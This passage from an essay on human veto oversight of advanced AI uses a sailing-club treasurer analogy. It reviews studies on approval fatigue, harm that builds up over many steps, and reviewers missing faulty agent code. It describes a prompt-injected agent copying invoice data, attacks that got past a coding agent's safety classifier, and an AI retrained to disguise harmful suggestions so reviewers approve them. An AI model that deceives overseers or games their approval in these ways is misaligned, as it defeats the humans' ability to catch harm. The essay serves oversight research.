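| Harmless | 990 | 19.8 | 970.2 |

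On average, the treasurer lets 5.5 harmful suggestions through and wrongly refuses about 20 harmless ones. Her veto prevents nearly half the harm, which may well justify the trouble. Being more careful would hardly help, because 5 harmful suggestions would get through even if she caught all the visible ones. Adding an equally skilled reviewer with a separate veto would reduce the 5.5 to 5.05 and nearly double the false refusals, to about 39. Making one hidden harm visible to the treasurer would prevent twice as much harm as adding the second reviewer.

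A veto at each step can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the club has a reserve of £50,000 and the treasurer refuses to spend more than 2% of what remains in any one step. The oracle keeps suggesting purchases that cost 1% of what remains, starting with £500 for new ropes. Her rule never blocks a purchase, but after 100 steps the club has only about 37% of its reserve left (0.99¹⁰⁰), or £18,300.

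A rule about the total would have worked better. If she had refused to let the reserve fall below 80% of its original value, she would have blocked the 23rd purchase. But she can write such rules only for totals she thinks of tracking. The guardrail on Bengio's predictor has a similar weakness if it checks each answer separately.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people notice harm that builds up over several steps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine by itself.

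The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them between four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
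| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Seeing the history helped a good deal. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on how several steps connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

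The volunteers had an advantage because the researchers already knew the combined effect and could write it down. In a separate test, software that tracked where each file came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations by itself, which was possible because computers can record every copy of a file. No comparable record shows that a series of sensible suggestions is gradually making the sailing club dependent on one supplier. A superhuman oracle's suggestions could also combine in ways that the reviewer had no concept for and her software had no way to represent.

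### Reviewers who could refuse but don't

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. The treasurer, who catches 90% of the visible harm, approves a similar share of suggestions, 97.6%. When nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer and a careless one can have almost the same approval rate.

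In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

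Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands whose danger was plain from the text. If the treasurer were that inattentive, 9.3 of the 10 harmful suggestions would get through instead of 5.5. An oracle could get harmful suggestions past her without superhuman cunning if it made enough harmless ones first.

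*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue and notes that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified it as a central weakness. False refusals probably make it worse. Fewer than one in five of the treasurer's refusals stop anything harmful, so refusing will usually seem to her like a waste of time.

Many people stop reviewing each step. According to Anthropic's February figures, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption may come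 after the harmful action. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners said they check the result after the agent has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little monitoring.

Setting rules in advance might avoid the fatigue of approving every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 113 participants without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or refused each action, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

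The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 did so because a person approved them when asked. This shows that people who choose to be consulted may still approve actions they never requested. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show exactly why the rules did worse.

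Reviewers can also miss faults when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the automatic checks, so the programmers could find them only by reading the code carefully or testing it themselves. They fixed these faults in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

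Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups were small. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

A good programmer could have found every one of these faults. The actions a superhuman oracle suggests might have flaws that no reviewer could find, so the person carrying out those actions could well do worse at catching flaws than the programmers did, and feel just as confident.

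### When the AI is usually right

A reviewer who knows less than the oracle has another problem. When the two disagree, the mistake is usually hers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the position of an executor with a veto. The researchers measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, where 1 means one standard deviation.

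"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, letting people decide made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns. When identifying birds from photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

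*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, but it has since returned in studies of newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself.

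Someone using a superhuman oracle would be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. If she overruled it whenever she disagreed, she would probably get worse results on average. That might be worthwhile if her refusals occasionally prevented a disaster, since a veto is meant to prevent harm, not to improve average accuracy. These experiments can't show whether her refusals would do that, because they mostly score accuracy or quality across many cases, and a rare disaster would hardly affect the result. They do suggest that she would be poor at telling which of the oracle's surprising suggestions were bad.

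### A safe way to refuse

Suppose the oracle is guiding the treasurer and a crane driver as they lift a yacht out of the water. While the yacht hangs in its slings, the wind rises and the oracle suggests something that makes the treasurer uneasy. If she refuses, the yacht stays swinging in the air, so she may well accept a suggestion she would have refused while the yacht was still afloat.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs real alternatives. She must be able to inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the work, withdraw the system's access and restore a safe state. If the system has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

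Before each step, the treasurer can protect herself by asking the oracle to forecast what will happen if she takes that step and then refuses every later suggestion. Before the lift, an accurate answer would warn her that the boat could be left hanging in a rising wind. She could then find someone who knows how to lower it without the oracle's help, or wait for a calmer day.

A series of steps can also be harder to reverse than any one of them. She can cancel a single rise in the mooring fee, but if she raises it five times and a third of the members join another club, lowering it again may not bring them back.

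### What EU law asks of an overseer

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, providers must design "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a stop in a safe state.

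The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 14 therefore covers the reviewer's ability to refuse and her need for a safe way to stop. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and it doesn't generally require them to approve each step. A company could provide every feature on the list and still have overseers who approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did.

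These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The sailing club's oracle would probably not count as high-risk.

### Suggestions selected for approval

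The treasurer's approval is some evidence that a suggestion is safe, because she is less likely to approve harmful suggestions. In the earlier example, 1% of the oracle's suggestions were harmful, compared with 0.56% of those she approved.

Now suppose developers retrain the oracle to make suggestions she will approve. It stops making the five that looked harmful, but it could replace them with either harmless suggestions or harmful ones that look harmless, and she would approve both. If more than one in ten of the replacements are harmful and the rest are safe, more than 5.5 harmful suggestions will get through, so the retraining will have made things worse.

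If it disguises two of the five, for instance, seven harmful suggestions get through. Her only refusals are now the 20 or so false ones, so the oracle appears from her records to have improved. She is also about equally likely to approve harmful and harmless suggestions, so her approval no longer helps to tell them apart.

Even without any training, a veto can select for suggestions whose harm the user misses. When she refuses one, she usually asks for another, and each new suggestion gives her another chance to miss the harm, as repeated proposals do with Bengio's guardrail. An oracle that could predict her reactions would need only one attempt to get a harmful suggestion past her.

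MONA, which rewards each step separately, offers partial protection because it gives no extra reward for a trick that takes many steps to work. The system could still learn single-step tricks, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to deal with. Their view is reasonable for current systems, but a superhuman oracle might be able to mislead a reviewer with a single suggestion.

Developers can also keep the decisions of a separate group of reviewers out of training. If the regular reviewers approve nearly every action and the separate group refuses many more, the oracle has probably learned to please the regular reviewers. This comparison won't reveal a harm that both groups overlook.

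### Previews and committees

Reviewers could ask the oracle what its suggestion would lead to. But as Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15*, even a well-meaning AI may not be able to warn them of a problem if it doesn't know where it is wrong about their values.

Suppose the oracle recommends selling the club's old wooden dinghies to a dealer, and predicts that he will strip off the brass fittings and burn the hulls. If it also predicts that the treasurer would hate this, it will suggest a different buyer. If it wrongly predicts that she won't care what happens to the boats, it will leave the burning out of the preview, which has to be short. It will mention the burning only if it is unsure whether she would object.

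An honest oracle would tell the treasurer about the burning if she asked what the dealer planned to do, but she would have to think to ask. If the plan were as complicated as those Yudkowsky had in mind, she might not know what to ask.

A better reviewer might think of more questions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a large committee of human-level AIs, all dedicated to some goal G, that checks a superintelligence's actions. If the committee can tell which actions serve G, the superintelligence and the committee together pursue G. Anyone who denies this must believe that the superintelligence could always trick the committee, however thorough it was.

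Armstrong uses the argument to defend the orthogonality thesis, but it also creates a dilemma for people who rely on a veto. If overseers can check a superintelligence, they can make it serve any goal they have, including a criminal one. If it can always deceive them, their veto doesn't prevent harm. Armstrong accepts that his argument fails for an AI so far beyond human ability that it could trick or seduce any group of human-level minds, but he thinks the argument works for moderately superintelligent AIs, or if extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

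In practice, a committee might fall between these extremes, catching most tricks but missing a few. The risk would then depend mainly on how much damage one missed trick could do. Some suggestions, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to invent. An oracle with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to trick anyone, so the committee would only have to look for mistakes.

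Tests of AI reviewers so far also fall between the extremes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come just from memorising the answers. But a superintelligence didn't design the attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how a committee would do against one.

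### Reviewing steps or reviewing plans

The treasurer could ask for a whole plan instead of the next action. If she saw all 100 purchases in one list, she would notice that they used up 63% of the reserve. She would also see that the yacht would hang from a crane while she waited for further advice. With only one decision to make, she could give it more attention.

There is some evidence that people review plans more critically than individual requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But people reject plans for many reasons, perhaps often because they prefer a different approach, so the figures don't show that they notice more dangers in plans.

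A plan also leaves things out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. "Pay the boatyard its deposit" is a sensible line in a plan, but a wrong account number will show up only when the payment is ready to send. A plan can't include what nobody knows yet, such as the weather on the day of the lift.

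People can trust a plan too much because it reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix poor plans and correct execution errors. But it didn't teach them when to trust the agent, perhaps because even its bad plans looked plausible. In some tasks, people's changes made the plans worse.

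Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem when people reviewed what an agent had already done. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. Full records of the agent's steps were too long to read comfortably, while summaries hid mistakes in individual steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve supervised attempts ended with a wrong answer.

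The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a better display could make a reviewer feel safer without reducing her risk much.

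*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers already combine setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and checking the results. Checking only the results is risky because some actions can't be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that checking results afterward doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and argues for supervising agents while they work.

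An approved plan can also make individual steps easier to judge. A £500 payment to a marketing firm might look ordinary by itself, but the treasurer has a reason to question it if the plan doesn't mention marketing. She could approve a budget for the year, check the amount and account number on each payment, and take extra time over anything irreversible, such as giving up the club's moorings.

This would stop the slow spending as soon as it reached the budget limit. It probably wouldn't save the wooden dinghies. The sale would be in the plan, the price would be fair, and the money would arrive in the right account. Nothing she checked would show what the dealer was going to do with the boats.
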